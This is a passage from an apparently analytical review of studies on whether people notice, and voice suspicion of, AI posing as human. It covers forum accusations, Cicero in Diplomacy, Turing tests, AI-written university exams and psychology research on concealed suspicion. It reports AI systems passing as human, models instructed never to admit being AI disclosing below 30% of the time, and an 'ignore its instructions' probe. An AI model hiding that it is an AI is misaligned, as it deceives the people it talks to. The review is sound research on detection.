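Morgenstern and colleagues suggest that accusations track AI features so poorly because people often react to a mismatch between a text and its setting. They found that the students associated AI with neutral, unemotional writing, whereas Wikipedia editors associated it with enthusiasm and a promotional tone. A cheerful paragraph stands out in an encyclopedia and a flat one stands out in a personal message, whoever wrote them. If they are right, training a model on a forum's own successful comments, as the Zurich researchers did in their Community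 Aligned condition, should remove much of what provokes accusations.

The Wikipedia data also show how much a count can depend on a few people. Of the 797 editors who placed tags, three placed 70% of the tags that the researchers could trace to an editor. Editors placed 2,717 tags in the 14 months before December 2025 and 9,165 in the ten months starting that December. AI text may have become more common or easier to notice, but a few editors with more spare time could produce much the same rise.

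### Bot accusations on Twitter

People were already using the word "bot" less literally before ChatGPT became popular. *You are a Bot!* (Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, 2023) collected 22 million English Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 that contained the word, and used a classifier trained on 2,000 hand-labeled examples to identify about 9 million accusations. Up to 2016, the words most closely associated with "bot" in these replies included "software", "script" and "machine". From 2017, they included "troll", "idiot" and "moron", and many of the accusations came up in arguments about elections, vaccines or Brexit.

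The researchers also used Botometer, a tool that estimates how automated an account looks, to score 13,638 accounts that at least two people had directly called bots. Before 2017, accounts with more accusers tended to have slightly higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.23, where 1 would be perfect agreement). From 2017 on, the relationship almost vanished (0.08). Assenmacher and colleagues advise against using accusations to train or test bot detectors.

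The correlations may understate how well Twitter's users spotted bots. Botometer makes mistakes, which would weaken any correlation. For more than a third of the accusations, the original tweet or its account was also no longer available when the researchers collected the data. If Twitter had removed many of the blatant bots by then, the comparison would leave out accounts that users had correctly called bots. But these errors would not easily explain why "bot" came to be associated with "idiot".

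### Guessing as a game on r/RealOrAI

On r/RealOrAI, people post images, videos and audio clips, and other users say whether an AI made them. Because the forum exists for these judgments, users are unlikely to stay silent for fear of seeming rude or of the moderators. The results do not carry over directly to written comments, but they show how people judge when they have little reason to hold back.

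Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied posts whose submitters already knew the answer. The submitter sends the answer privately to a moderation bot, which waits 12 hours before it reveals the answer and summarises what the commenters thought. For 285 posts there was both a verified answer and a community verdict:

| | Community said AI | Community said real | Total |
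|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **AI-generated** | 95 | 24 | 119 |
| **Real** | 55 | 111 | 166 |

The community judged 72.3% of the posts correctly, compared with about 58% if it had called every item real. It caught 80% of the AI items but misjudged 33% of the real ones. Over the year, its odds of mistaking a real item for AI grew by about 16% a month. Individual commenters who explained their reasoning were right 66% of the time, while always answering "real" would have been right for about 63% of the posts they discussed.

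These users leaned towards "AI" even though the forum requires anyone who gives that verdict to explain it, which should if anything discourage it. The forum also bans users from posting the answer in the comments, which probably hides some of the best evidence. Fewer than 4% of the reasoned comments cite a check of where the item came from, such as a reverse image search, and Elmas suggests that this ban keeps people from posting what they find.

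If AI posts are rare on an ordinary forum, error rates like these would make most accusations there false. Suppose that 100 posts out of 10,000 come from an AI, and readers judge them as r/RealOrAI does. They would flag about 80 of the AI posts and about 3,280 of the human ones. Readers who are not playing a guessing game would surely accuse far fewer people. But even if they made only a tenth as many false accusations and still caught all 80 AI posts, about four in five accusations would be false.

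### Whether a rule on paper keeps people quiet

Forum rules evidently do not stop all accusations of AI use. Hacker News discourages insinuations but still has plenty of them. Miklian and Katsos drew on the site for their sample of accusations, and tptacek complained of "a pretty big problem" with commenters accusing people at random, even when spelling mistakes showed that a human had written the text. On Science Forums, where the ban is explicit, swansont had to repeat the ban within weeks and was still scolding members a year later.

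This makes it even harder to believe that Rule 3 alone silenced many confident users on ChangeMyView. But the comparison is loose. Hacker News never clearly prohibited accusations of AI use, and calling things "AI slop" was still becoming more common after the Zurich experiment ended. ChangeMyView's moderators may also have deleted some accusations.

The number of accusations on a forum also doesn't show how many its rules prevented. Suppose 1,000 readers suspect accounts of using AI, and 200 would say so if they could. A rule that silences 150 of them still leaves 50 accusations, enough for regular users to complain about. To estimate the effect, researchers would need a comparison, such as the periods before and after a forum changed its rule. Lloyd and colleagues note that published AI rules in general don't show how people behave, although earlier research suggests that a rule can influence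 behaviour by clarifying what a community expects, even when nobody enforces it effectively.

A rule against accusations may also change which suspicions people voice, since mild doubts are the easiest to keep quiet. The remaining accusations would then be a poor sample of what readers suspected, and no single multiplier would correct for the missing ones.

Counts of accusations can therefore mislead in both directions. On a forum that restricts accusations, a low count may conceal much suspicion, and where "AI" is a common insult, a high count may mostly reflect dislike of the writing. The Zurich researchers would have faced the second problem if users had made accusations. Five accusations against their 1,532 archived comments would have been no evidence that anyone could tell AI comments from human ones if 1,532 human comments in the same threads had also drawn five.

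## Unvoiced suspicion or no suspicion: the Cicero games

Unlike a forum reader, who can move on to another thread, a player of the board game Diplomacy who suspects a bot still has to negotiate with it. In 2022, researchers at Meta entered an AI called Cicero in online Diplomacy games without telling the other players which games it was in. They reported that nobody's in-game messages showed a belief that an AI was playing. Two years later, another team told players that they would face a computer and asked them to pick it out, and those players expressed plenty of suspicion. The two studies differed in too many ways to show that the 2022 players had also been suspicious but kept quiet.

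### The 2022 games

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for territory. Every turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then submit their moves simultaneously. A player can rarely advance without someone else's support, so players constantly make promises, but the rules don't bind them to keep any.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero, which combined a small language model with a planning program that chose its moves and steered its messages. The researchers entered it in a league on webDiplomacy, where players had five minutes to negotiate each turn and could not see one another's usernames during a game. Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people and averaged more than twice their score. Each game had six human players, so the average opponent met Cicero about three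 times.

The researchers wrote that Cicero "passed as a human player" in all 40 games. They also recorded a player's remark, in a chat after a game, that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot. The remark did not lead other players in the league to detect Cicero.

webDiplomacy tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes let them play against AI agents. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for not telling players more. The researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human when players had not been told which player it was, and they expected players who knew about it to treat it differently. In an earlier experiment with a version of Diplomacy that has no messages, several players said they had tried to identify the AI in order to attack it, though they often failed.

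Cicero sometimes contradicted itself or sent messages that made no sense in the game. Bakhtin and colleagues thought these mistakes had probably not raised more suspicion because players were short of time and humans occasionally make similar ones. They suggested that games with longer negotiations would be a harder test.

Cicero's developers had also removed many of the mistakes before anyone could see them. Together, 16 classifiers trained to recognise nonsense rejected about half of the language model's messages. Another filter blocked roughly 100 words and phrases, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet", because the model tended to invent things about its personal life and past games. Like the human review of the Zurich comments, this filtering limits how far the result applies to cruder bots.

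### What could keep a suspecting player quiet

Cicero and its opponents exchanged an average of 292 messages per game in at most 80 minutes of negotiation, so a player who stopped to discuss whether Austria was a bot had less time to arrange the next attack.

webDiplomacy's *Rulebook* also tells players to avoid making cheating accusations in games, in private messages or on the forum, and to take them privately to the moderators. The rule was already in force in May 2022, before Cicero arrived, when cdngooner (2022) complained in *Accusation of Cheating* that an opponent had made a false accusation during a game. The site's lead developer confirmed that accusations in game chat were against the rules. Another user recalled that players on a different Diplomacy site had ganged up on someone who made such an accusation and forced them out of the game.

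It is unclear whether players would have applied this rule to bots. The rule gives playing with several accounts and conspiring with friends as examples of cheating, but does not mention AI. Since webDiplomacy openly took part in AI research, a player might have assumed that any bot was there with permission. Such a player would have had no reason to fear the rule, and little reason to report anything. The rule also did not stop everyone, as the complaint that started the forum thread shows.

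A player who suspected a bot also needed allies. Accusing another player directly could ruin a useful partnership, especially if that player turned out to be human. But telling a third player could be very useful, because anyone who wanted to attack the bot, as players had in the earlier experiment, would have done better with help.

Bakhtin and colleagues do not specify whether the "in-game messages" they searched include messages between players other than Cicero, which Cicero could not see. A player who thought that Austria was a bot would more naturally say so to Germany than to Austria, so if the researchers searched only Cicero's own conversations, they would have missed the most likely place for a player to share a suspicion. They also do not mention any reports to the site's moderators.

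The only recorded suspicion was voiced after a game had ended, when the player no longer needed anyone's support. We would expect this timing if players were suppressing suspicion during games, but a single remark is weak evidence.

Players' moves also give some evidence of whether they suspected Cicero. If many of them had secretly identified it and turned on it, it would probably not have scored twice the human average. But a player might have suspected Cicero and cooperated anyway because the deal was good. According to Brown and colleagues, Cicero coordinated its moves with other players less well than pairs of humans did. Players' distrust could explain this, but so could weaker negotiating by Cicero.

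### The 2024 follow-up

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 more games with Cicero. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Before play, they told everyone that a computer would be among the players. During the game they asked each person to guess whether each opponent was human. Players also had to mark every message they received as true or a lie, and could mark those they sent as true, a lie or neutral.

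The researchers scored the guesses with the F-score. It combines precision (*P*), the share of the opponents called bots that really were bots, with recall (*R*), the share of the bots that players caught:

*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The average score, out of a perfect 1, was 0.58 after the first turn of moves and 0.81 at the end of the game. People playing Cicero for the first time reached 0.77 by the end, and returning players did better. The researchers concluded that people can "reliably (but not perfectly)" identify Cicero, and that it can no longer pass as human once people know that such AIs exist.

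These scores are less impressive than they look, because Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats and made up about two thirds of the opponents a human faced. A player who flipped a coin for each opponent would have scored about 0.57, and one who called everybody a bot would have scored about 0.8. The rise from 0.58 to 0.81 could mean that players learned to recognise Cicero, or just that they became readier to say "bot". Separate precision and recall figures would have helped to tell which, but Wongkamjan and colleagues do not give them for these guesses. The players were not very confident. In 42 survey responses, 29% agreed that they could identify all the AIs and 33% disagreed.

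The marks on messages are better evidence that players noticed a difference between Cicero and humans. Players marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, against 7.1% of those from other humans. They also admitted to 273 lies to Cicero and 45 to humans, or about 5% and 2% of the messages they sent to each. Someone who thought that every opponent was a bot would have had no reason to treat the two groups so differently. Still, players may have lied to Cicero more because it was winning (it won 20 of the 24 games) rather than because they had recognised it.

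Players were poor judges of honesty in any case, catching only five of the 45 lies that other humans told them. By the researchers' rough automatic measure, Cicero broke its commitments to humans about half as often as humans broke theirs to one another.

### Why the two studies do not settle the matter

| | Bakhtin and colleagues | Wongkamjan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Games** | 40 | 24 |
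| **Players in each game** | Six humans and one Cicero | Two to four humans, with Cicero in the other seats |
| **Negotiation time** | 5 minutes a turn | 10 minutes a turn |
| **What players knew** | The site took part in AI research | A computer was playing in their game |
| **Evidence of suspicion** | Remarks that players chose to make | A guess about every opponent and a mark on every message |

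The players in 2022 may have suppressed their suspicion, and the later players may have voiced more because the researchers gave them a place and a reason to record it. But the later players also had twice as long to study each message, and they could compare several copies of Cicero in the same game. Cicero was well known by then, and some of them had played it before. Any of these changes could have created suspicion that the earlier players never had.

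Another difference, according to Wongkamjan and colleagues, is that Meta's researchers asked players afterwards whether any opponent was a computer. Bakhtin and colleagues report no such answers in their paper. Their supplement's account of disclosure describes only telling the players about Cicero, asking for consent to publish their conversations and offering them a way to contact the team. If the researchers did ask, the answers would be valuable, provided that players gave them before learning that Cicero was a computer.

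### Truth-default theory

The players in 2022 may also have voiced no suspicion because they had none. That would fit truth-default theory, a well-developed theory from Levine, a professor of communication, which holds that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. Without a trigger, the thought that a statement might be false "does not even come to mind", so people don't weigh it up and decide to trust it. A trigger might be an obvious motive to lie, a statement the listener knows is wrong or a warning from someone else.

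Levine does not regard this as a failing. Most people are honest most of the time, so believing them usually gives the right answer, and communication would break down if people didn't believe each other. But this also means that a liar who avoids the triggers for suspicion will often succeed.

The theory grew out of an experiment that Levine helped to run as a graduate student. The researchers deliberately made some participants suspicious, but even those participants tended to believe what they heard. Many later experiments have had similar results. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, Levine writes that people who have to sort truths from lies are right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. He adds that they believe more often than they doubt, even after a warning.

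Such experiments cannot show how often people think about honesty unprompted, because the task itself raises the question. Clare (2019), in *Documenting the Truth-Default*, studied unprompted judgements of honesty and found that they are infrequent. An evaluation that relies on prompted judgements can measure how well people tell an AI from a human once they consider the possibility, but not how often they would consider it.

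In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) applies the theory to AI and misinformation. Extending it to Cicero requires further argument, because Diplomacy players do not assume that everyone is honest. But a player can doubt a promise while taking for granted that a person made it. Players could also mistake messages that might otherwise give an AI away for ordinary deceit. If Cicero contradicted itself, for example, an opponent could conclude that it was planning a betrayal. This would help explain why the 2024 players marked so many of its messages as lies even though it kept its commitments fairly well.

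On this view, the 2024 warning created suspicions that the 2022 players had never had. To distinguish this from suppression, researchers would have needed a group of players who knew about the computer but weren't asked to identify it. If that group had stayed silent while the others named suspects, suppression would have been the better explanation. Neither study included such a group. Asking players without warning them is harder, though some questions reveal less than others.

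Most of the 82 players seem more likely to have had no firm suspicion than to have hidden one. Many met Cicero more than once, they could have gained by exposing it to an ally, and their moves show no sign of a campaign against it. As on ChangeMyView, passing doubts are harder to rule out, because they would have left no trace in the messages or the score.

### How people probe when they do suspect

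A suspicious player may also have tested Cicero without saying anything that the researchers would have recognised as suspicion. *REALITYTEST* (2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, shows how varied such tests can be. The researchers gave 784 people from 49 countries short imaginary conversations, such as an exchange with customer service or a match on a dating app. They asked what the participants would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI, and collected 3,152 replies in five languages:

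| What the reply did | Share of replies | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Asked directly | 30.9% | "Are you human or an AI chatbot?" |
| Asked about the other party's life or role | 18.0% | "Are you married?" |
| Asked for something an AI might be unable to do | 10.7% | "Can we video call?" |
| Tried a trick that works on AI systems | 3.2% | Telling it to ignore its instructions and give a pancake recipe |
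| Made no explicit attempt to find out | 37.3% | Checking the context, or leaving the conversation |

Searching a transcript for words like "bot" and "AI" would find most of the direct questions but miss nearly all of the indirect ones, because a question about marriage or a video call looks like small talk. In the Cicero games, a player who asked an opponent about their time zone might have been checking whether a person would answer, or planning the next game.

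Participants asked direct questions less often in the dating scenarios, where they more often asked for something an AI might be unable to do. The researchers think this is because a direct question could offend a real match. A Diplomacy player would have the same worry about an ally. Direct questions were rarest in scenarios where someone was using an AI to deceive the participant, which is also where an evaluator would most like to see them.

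These percentages are not estimates of how often people voice suspicion in real life, because the conversations were hypothetical and the instructions told participants to investigate. Some of the replies with no explicit attempt came from people who had misunderstood the task. Still, fewer than a third of participants asked directly, even though they did not risk losing a date or an ally by asking. The share is probably lower when a real relationship is at stake and nobody has told people to investigate.

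A direct question might not get an honest answer either, so a person who expects a denial has little reason to ask. The researchers put the participants' direct questions to 17 text models, which disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time. When the researchers told some of the best performers never to say they were AI, disclosure fell below 30%.

### Prompted judges in recent Turing tests

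Cicero dates from 2022, and people who know they may be talking to an AI now find it harder to tell. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each judge converse by text with one human and one AI at the same time, then decide which was the human. Three AI systems were judged to be the human at least half the time.

UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of cases and LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56% when the models had instructions to play a particular human character. Without these instructions, the rates were only 36% and 38%. Conversations lasted five minutes, or 15 in a repeat of the study. Newer models have since replaced both models.

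Time pressure and truth-default theory can't explain these mistakes as easily as they could explain silence in the Cicero games. The judges knew that one of their two partners was an AI, had nothing else to do and had to give an answer. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) notes that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy. The returning players in the 2024 Cicero games may have done better because they had met that particular AI before.

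Judges also did poorly in Finnish, a language in which researchers had expected AI to struggle. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), 47% of the 36 final judgements were correct, 44% were wrong and 8% were undecided. Of all judgements, including those made before the final one, 24% were undecided. A field evaluation that counted only outright accusations would miss such doubts.

*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to the ChangeMyView experiment because it tested whole discussions. It showed 203 people a real Reddit discussion next to one written by an AI and asked which was human. They were right 61% of the time. Readers on ChangeMyView had no warning and no second version to compare, and the researchers there had put more effort into making the comments convincing, so it is more plausible that few readers noticed anything.

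Even so, people can be suspicious and still be inaccurate. Each time a judge mistook GPT-4.5 for the human, they also mistook a real person for the AI.

People may still find it easier to recognize an AI from its speech than from its text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken dialogues were right 73% of the time. People who say nothing after hearing an AI speak could therefore have more well-founded suspicion than people who say nothing after only reading its messages.

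## Social and professional costs of voicing suspicion

A judge in a Turing test can mistake a person for an AI without hurting anyone, but elsewhere a mistaken accusation may insult a stranger, start a disciplinary case against a student or make the accuser look foolish. These risks can keep people from voicing suspicion even where no rule forbids it. Researchers rarely know who was suspicious, so the size of this effect is hard to measure in the field. Some psychology experiments avoid this problem by telling participants a secret and then checking who admits to knowing it.

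### Accusing a stranger of lying

*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment that measured how often people accuse a stranger of lying when the accusation can cost the stranger money. Paid participants on Prolific first wrote one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and earned a £2 bonus if a later reader believed the lie. Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each, earning 50 pence if they correctly decided whether it was true. The judges knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could reduce the writer's pay.

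Of the 510 judges who worked unaided, only 19% called the statement a lie. Their judgements were right 46% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers had trained an algorithm that was right 67% of the time. They showed its verdict to a second group of judges and offered it to a third group for 5 pence. In the third group, 31% bought it.

| Judges | Accused overall | Accused when the algorithm said "true" | Accused when the algorithm said "lie" |
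|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No algorithm | 19% | | |
| Saw the verdict without asking | 30% | 13% | 40% |
| Bought the verdict | 58% | 6% | 85% |

The researchers take the 19% as a sign that people are reluctant to accuse. It is weak evidence that people hide their suspicions, because each judge gave a single answer and nobody asked separately what the judge believed. Half the statements were false, so a judge who couldn't tell whether a statement was true would earn the same on average by answering "true" or "lie", and could avoid accusing the author without expecting to earn less.

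The verdict "lie" gave judges a reason to accuse, but 60% of those who saw it did not. They may have been reluctant to accuse, or they may have doubted the algorithm, since they knew only that it was better than humans on average. They also had little to gain, because the algorithm's "lie" verdicts were right 63% of the time, so following one would have earned a judge only about 13 pence more on average than defying it.

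Judges who had paid for the verdict followed it far more often, but they also tended to rate the algorithm more highly relative to human judges. They do not seem to have been much more inclined to accuse in general. In a fourth group, the researchers let people request the verdict but then withheld it. Those who had asked for it accused somewhat more often than those who had not (28% against 21%), but the difference could be due to chance.

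Unlike the judges, who had to answer, forum users who suspect a bot can stay silent, and their usernames appear next to any accusations they make. Both differences should make accusations rarer on a forum than in the experiment. The algorithm's effect probably carries over to forums better. If people accuse more readily when they can point to a machine's verdict, accusations of AI use may increase as AI detectors spread, even if readers are no more suspicious than before. An evaluator comparing counts from different years could mistake this increase for an improvement in people's ability to spot AI.

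### AI-written exams at the University of Reading

A university marker who suspects that an AI wrote an exam answer has more to consider than a stranger's bonus. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes a study at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. The researchers submitted exam answers written by GPT-4 from the accounts of 33 invented students, mixing 63 AI scripts with 1,134 real ones across five psychology modules. Students took the exams at home. Three modules required short answers of up to 200 words, and two required a 1,500-word essay. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with a standard prompt and changed its answers only by removing reference lists and adding minimal formatting to the essays. They did not discard weak answers.

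Markers flagged four of the 63 AI scripts (6%), and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. All four were among the 46 short-answer scripts, and none were among the 17 essays. On average, the AI scripts scored about half a degree class above the students' work, and only 16% of student scripts beat the median AI grade on the same module. The exception was a final-year module in which the three AI essays scored below most students' work, but nobody flagged those either.

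The markers were academic staff and trained PhD students. They did not know about the study, but nearly all knew students might use AI. ChatGPT was in the news every day, and the department had discussed it in meetings. University policy required students to submit their own work, so using AI was misconduct. The department advised markers to look for answers that seemed too good to be true, covered material outside the course, or cited references that did not support their claims. The exam software had no AI detector.

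Scarfe and colleagues counted a flag for any kind of poor academic practice as a detection, even if the marker proved nothing and did not mention AI. An independent moderator then reviewed the flagged scripts, the failing ones and a random sample of the rest. A marker would still have known that a flag might lead to a misconduct case against a student, and that AI use would be very hard to prove. OpenAI had withdrawn its detector, which recognised only 26% of AI text. Some markers who suspected AI put the exam questions through ChatGPT to compare the answers, or tried online detectors, but the university did not treat the results as proof of misconduct.

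The headline figure, that 94% of the AI scripts went undetected, is therefore the share that markers did not flag. Markers could have produced the same four flags by suspecting four scripts and reporting them all, or by suspecting 20 and reporting only four.

Markers seem more likely to have missed most of the scripts than to have suspected them and kept quiet. They had a duty to report concerns, and because marking was anonymous, they did not have to accuse a student they knew. A marker who doubted a script but was reluctant to report it could also have deducted marks for dubious references, and the high grades suggest that few did. However, a marking scheme leaves limited room to deduct marks on a hunch. "Too good to be true" is also an awkward reason to report someone, because it describes an excellent student as well as a cheat.

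As with accusations on r/ChangeMyView, the four flags are hard to interpret without knowing how often markers flagged human work. The study's detection figures cover only the AI scripts. A flag rate for student scripts would have been hard to compare with those figures, because the researchers think it very likely that some real students also used AI.

After the study, the researchers invited the markers to two sessions, both chaired by the head of the department, to explain the experiment and ask for feedback. A marker who had suspected a script and let it pass would have had to admit this in front of colleagues and the boss. An anonymous questionnaire would have made this easier to admit, particularly if it went out before anybody revealed the experiment. No later study seems to have asked markers privately about scripts they doubted but did not flag, so we can only guess how often markers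 failed to notice and how often they held back.

This study tested suspicion of AI directly, so its main result applies more directly here than that of the lying experiment. But the professional cost is specific to settings where a suspicion can trigger an official procedure. A forum user who calls a comment AI-written does not usually have to defend the claim to a misconduct panel. The result also dates from when universities were only starting to react to ChatGPT, and both the models and the markers have changed since.

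### Demand characteristics and the pact of ignorance

People who know they are taking part in research may also keep quiet because they want the research to succeed. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) gives an example of this goodwill. When Orne asked some acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they typically asked "Why?", while others who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically asked "Where?"

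Orne also described attempts to find a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. In one, the experimenter gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do per sheet, and promised to return eventually. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the participants did. In another version, a card told participants to tear up each sheet they finished, and they still continued for hours. These were informal trials with three or four people per group, so they can illustrate this compliance but not measure it.

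Orne used the term *demand characteristics* for all the cues that reveal an experiment's hypothesis to participants, including campus rumours, the laboratory, the experimenter's manner and the procedure. He argued that participants use these cues to work out the hypothesis and then tend, often without realising it, to behave in ways that support it. He called this playing the "good subject". When the purpose is too obvious, however, people may behave in ways that go against the hypothesis in an effort to be honest.

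Orne thought that participants' goodwill also spoils the interview after an experiment, by leading to what he called a "pact of ignorance". Participants understand that if they know too much, the researchers may have to throw out their data, and they want their time to have been useful. The experimenter doesn't want to lose the data either. So the experimenter asks a leading question about whether the participant noticed anything, the participant says no, and neither pursues the matter.

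Researchers use interviews of this kind to check that participants didn't suspect they were dealing with machines. In *Dynamic modulation of social influence by indirect reciprocity*, participants thought they were doing a perception task with two people in neighbouring rooms, but their partners were algorithms. The researchers asked indirect questions afterwards and concluded that every participant had believed the story. They may well be right, because a partner in another room that only makes perceptual estimates offers few clues that it is an algorithm. But this conclusion also let them keep everyone's data. According to the Association for Psychological Science, psychologists have used such "suspicion probes" for decades without verifying them experimentally, and some researchers would stop using them until someone verifies them.

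Orne's pact of ignorance requires participants who know they are in a study. It does not help explain the silence of r/ChangeMyView users, who did not know and so had no experiment to protect. The people who played Diplomacy against Cicero in 2024 knew they were being studied, but the researchers had asked them to pick out the computer, so a "good subject" would have named suspects freely and might have named too many.

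### Participants who conceal what they know

Researchers can measure how much participants hold back by having a confederate, who poses as another participant, tell people what the experiment is really about. After the experiment, the researchers ask everyone what they knew. Since they know who was told, they can directly calculate the voicing rate, which is the share of informed participants who admit what they knew.

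In *The relationship between awareness and verbal conditioning* (1970), Richman, Riddle and colleagues had 80 students make up sentences. For part of the session, the experimenter said "Good" whenever a sentence used "I" or "We". Beforehand, a confederate in the waiting area had told 40 of the students about this rule and added that they had better not mention the conversation. In the interview afterwards, 29 of these 40 (72.5%) stated the rule. Of the students who weren't tipped off, 65% worked out the rule for themselves and stated it in the interview.

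The students who received the tip used "I" and "We" much more often from the start, before the experimenter had praised anything, so the other 11 had probably been listening. But some of them may have stopped believing in the rule because the experimenter gave no praise during the last 30 sentences.

Far fewer people admit that they were tipped off. Levy (1967), whose experiment Richman and colleagues were repeating, told 16 people about the rule. They stated the rule more often than uninformed participants did, but only one admitted that someone had told them. Sagarin, Rhoads and Cialdini (1998) had a confederate give people the answer to a task, and only one of 81 admitted this. Newberry (1973) found that between 30% and 80% of participants lied about having received information, depending on the circumstances.

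In a later experiment, a confederate warned 69 psychology students that they were about to receive a fake personality profile. On a computer questionnaire, 36 of them (52%) showed that they were largely or fully aware of the deception. Far fewer admitted that someone had warned them.

*Probing Suspicion Among Participants in Deception Research* (Taylor and Shepperd, 1996) describes a case in which participants uncovered a deception on their own. Seven students were taking part in a pilot study that gave them false feedback on a task. The experimenter told them not to talk and left the room, but they compared their feedback and realised that it was false. The researchers learned of this only because an eighth participant had cancelled and a graduate student had taken the empty place. When the experimenter later announced that the study involved deception and asked three times whether anyone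 had been suspicious, none of the seven said anything.

| Who knew | What they had to reveal | How many did |
|---|---|---:|
| 16 people in Levy's experiment | That someone had told them | 1 (6%) |
| 81 people in the experiment by Sagarin and colleagues | That someone had told them | 1 (1%) |
| Participants in Newberry's experiments | That someone had told them | 20% to 70% |
| 40 students in the experiment by Richman and colleagues | The rule | 29 (72.5%) |
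| 69 students warned about a fake profile | That the profile was fake | 36 (52%) |
| Seven students in the study by Taylor and Shepperd | That the feedback was false | 0 |

Taylor and Shepperd's students could not reveal what they knew without admitting they had broken the rule against talking. They may also have wanted to protect the experiment or feared looking foolish if they were wrong. Since they had made the discovery together, each could see that the others were keeping quiet, so their silence is closer to one observation than to seven independent ones.

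The experiments in which people only had to state what they knew are the better guide to whether people will voice suspicion of AI. Someone who thinks a chat partner is a bot can say so without betraying a helpful stranger or confessing to breaking a rule, so Levy's 6% and the 1% from Sagarin and colleagues are poor estimates here. The results for the rule and the fake profile suggest that a direct question at the end of a study might get somewhere between half and three quarters of the people who know to say so. People may be less ready to mention a hunch about AI, which is usually weaker than something they have been told outright. The experiments also don't measure what people say when nobody asks them, as on a forum.

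Participants' behaviour doesn't always reveal their suspicion either. Six of Taylor and Shepperd's seven students filled in a questionnaire as though they still believed the feedback. In *The good-subject effect*, a confederate told 100 people what the study supposedly aimed to show, and they tended to act in ways that confirmed it, depending partly on their attitude to the experiment or the experimenter. So participants who treat an AI partner just like a human one have not necessarily been fooled. This argument is weaker for the 2022 Cicero games, because players who had spotted the AI stood to gain by acting on that knowledge.

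### What makes people more willing to admit it

Golding and Lichtenstein (1970) found that participants admitted more when the researchers told them their answers mattered for the study's scientific integrity. In Newberry's experiments, people were more honest on a questionnaire than when facing the experimenter. In a later experiment, 624 students also revealed slightly more awareness on a computer than in an interview, and slightly more when a correct guess about the study's purpose would earn them a $5 gift certificate.

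Rewards can encourage people to voice suspicion, but they can also distort what people report. In the experiment with the fake personality profiles, some students could earn extra course credit for correctly stating the study's purpose. These students showed more awareness of the deception but were less likely to admit that someone had warned them, perhaps because they feared losing the credit. In an AI evaluation, a reward for naming the bot would also tempt participants to guess, so the researchers would need to check how often they named a human instead.

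People who fear being judged are sometimes more open. Wuebben, Straits and Crowle (1982), in *Confession of prior knowledge about experimental procedures*, varied how anxious participants were about the experimenter's opinion of them and how committed they felt to the experiment. Anxious participants were more honest about their prior knowledge, and so were uncommitted ones. The effect of commitment fits Orne's view that participants conceal things partly out of loyalty to the research. It also suggests that people with little attachment to a study, presumably including many who take part only for money, might be relatively frank about suspecting an AI.

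### Fear of losing payment

People who depend on payment for taking part may also have a reason to hide what they know. In a survey of 456 students, 39% said that worry about losing credit or payment would influence whether they told an experimenter about a suspicion, and 44% said the same of worry about ruining the study. Asked about the average participant, 59% named credit or payment. But the question covered reasons for telling as well as reasons for keeping quiet, so some students may have feared losing credit if they did not speak up. The students were also answering about an imagined situation.

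Reassurance does not seem to solve the problem. The researchers in the 624-student experiment promised everyone that their answers would not affect their credit, but most of those who had received a tip still revealed little. Either they did not trust the promise (one of Orne's participants had told him that "Psychologists always lie!") or credit was not their main concern.

All of this evidence comes from students, and there seems to be no direct test of whether paid online workers hide suspicions to protect their pay. The closest evidence concerns the wish to please researchers. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, researchers told some Prolific workers the hypothesis of the study they were in. The three studies involved a game about sharing money, a moral dilemma and an attempt to change attitudes towards a group. The workers took in the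 hypothesis, but it did not measurably change their behaviour, judgements or attitudes. These workers may have little urge to play the "good subject", but they could still keep quiet about a suspicion because they fear that the researcher will reject their work or because typing an explanation takes unpaid time.

Participants who guess a study's purpose may not say so, even when the study ends with an open question about it. *Moral echoes*, an experiment on how people respond to music, included a box in which participants could say what they thought the study was really about. Only 26 made a genuine guess, and 16 of them were right or close. Everyone else left the box blank or wrote something like "N/A" or "Thank you". When the researchers removed the 16 and repeated their analysis, most results held, but two differences in how lively the music seemed to listeners were no longer statistically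 significant. Some of the people who left the box blank may also have guessed the purpose but wanted to finish. If there were many of them, removing 16 people was not enough.

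## Refusal and disagreement in studies of AI persuasion

To measure persuasion, researchers need to know who disagreed, including people who would rather leave than argue. Paid studies give participants a financial reason to stay and then ask all of them for an opinion. Field studies let people leave freely but often don't record why they left.

### Attitude scales and deltas

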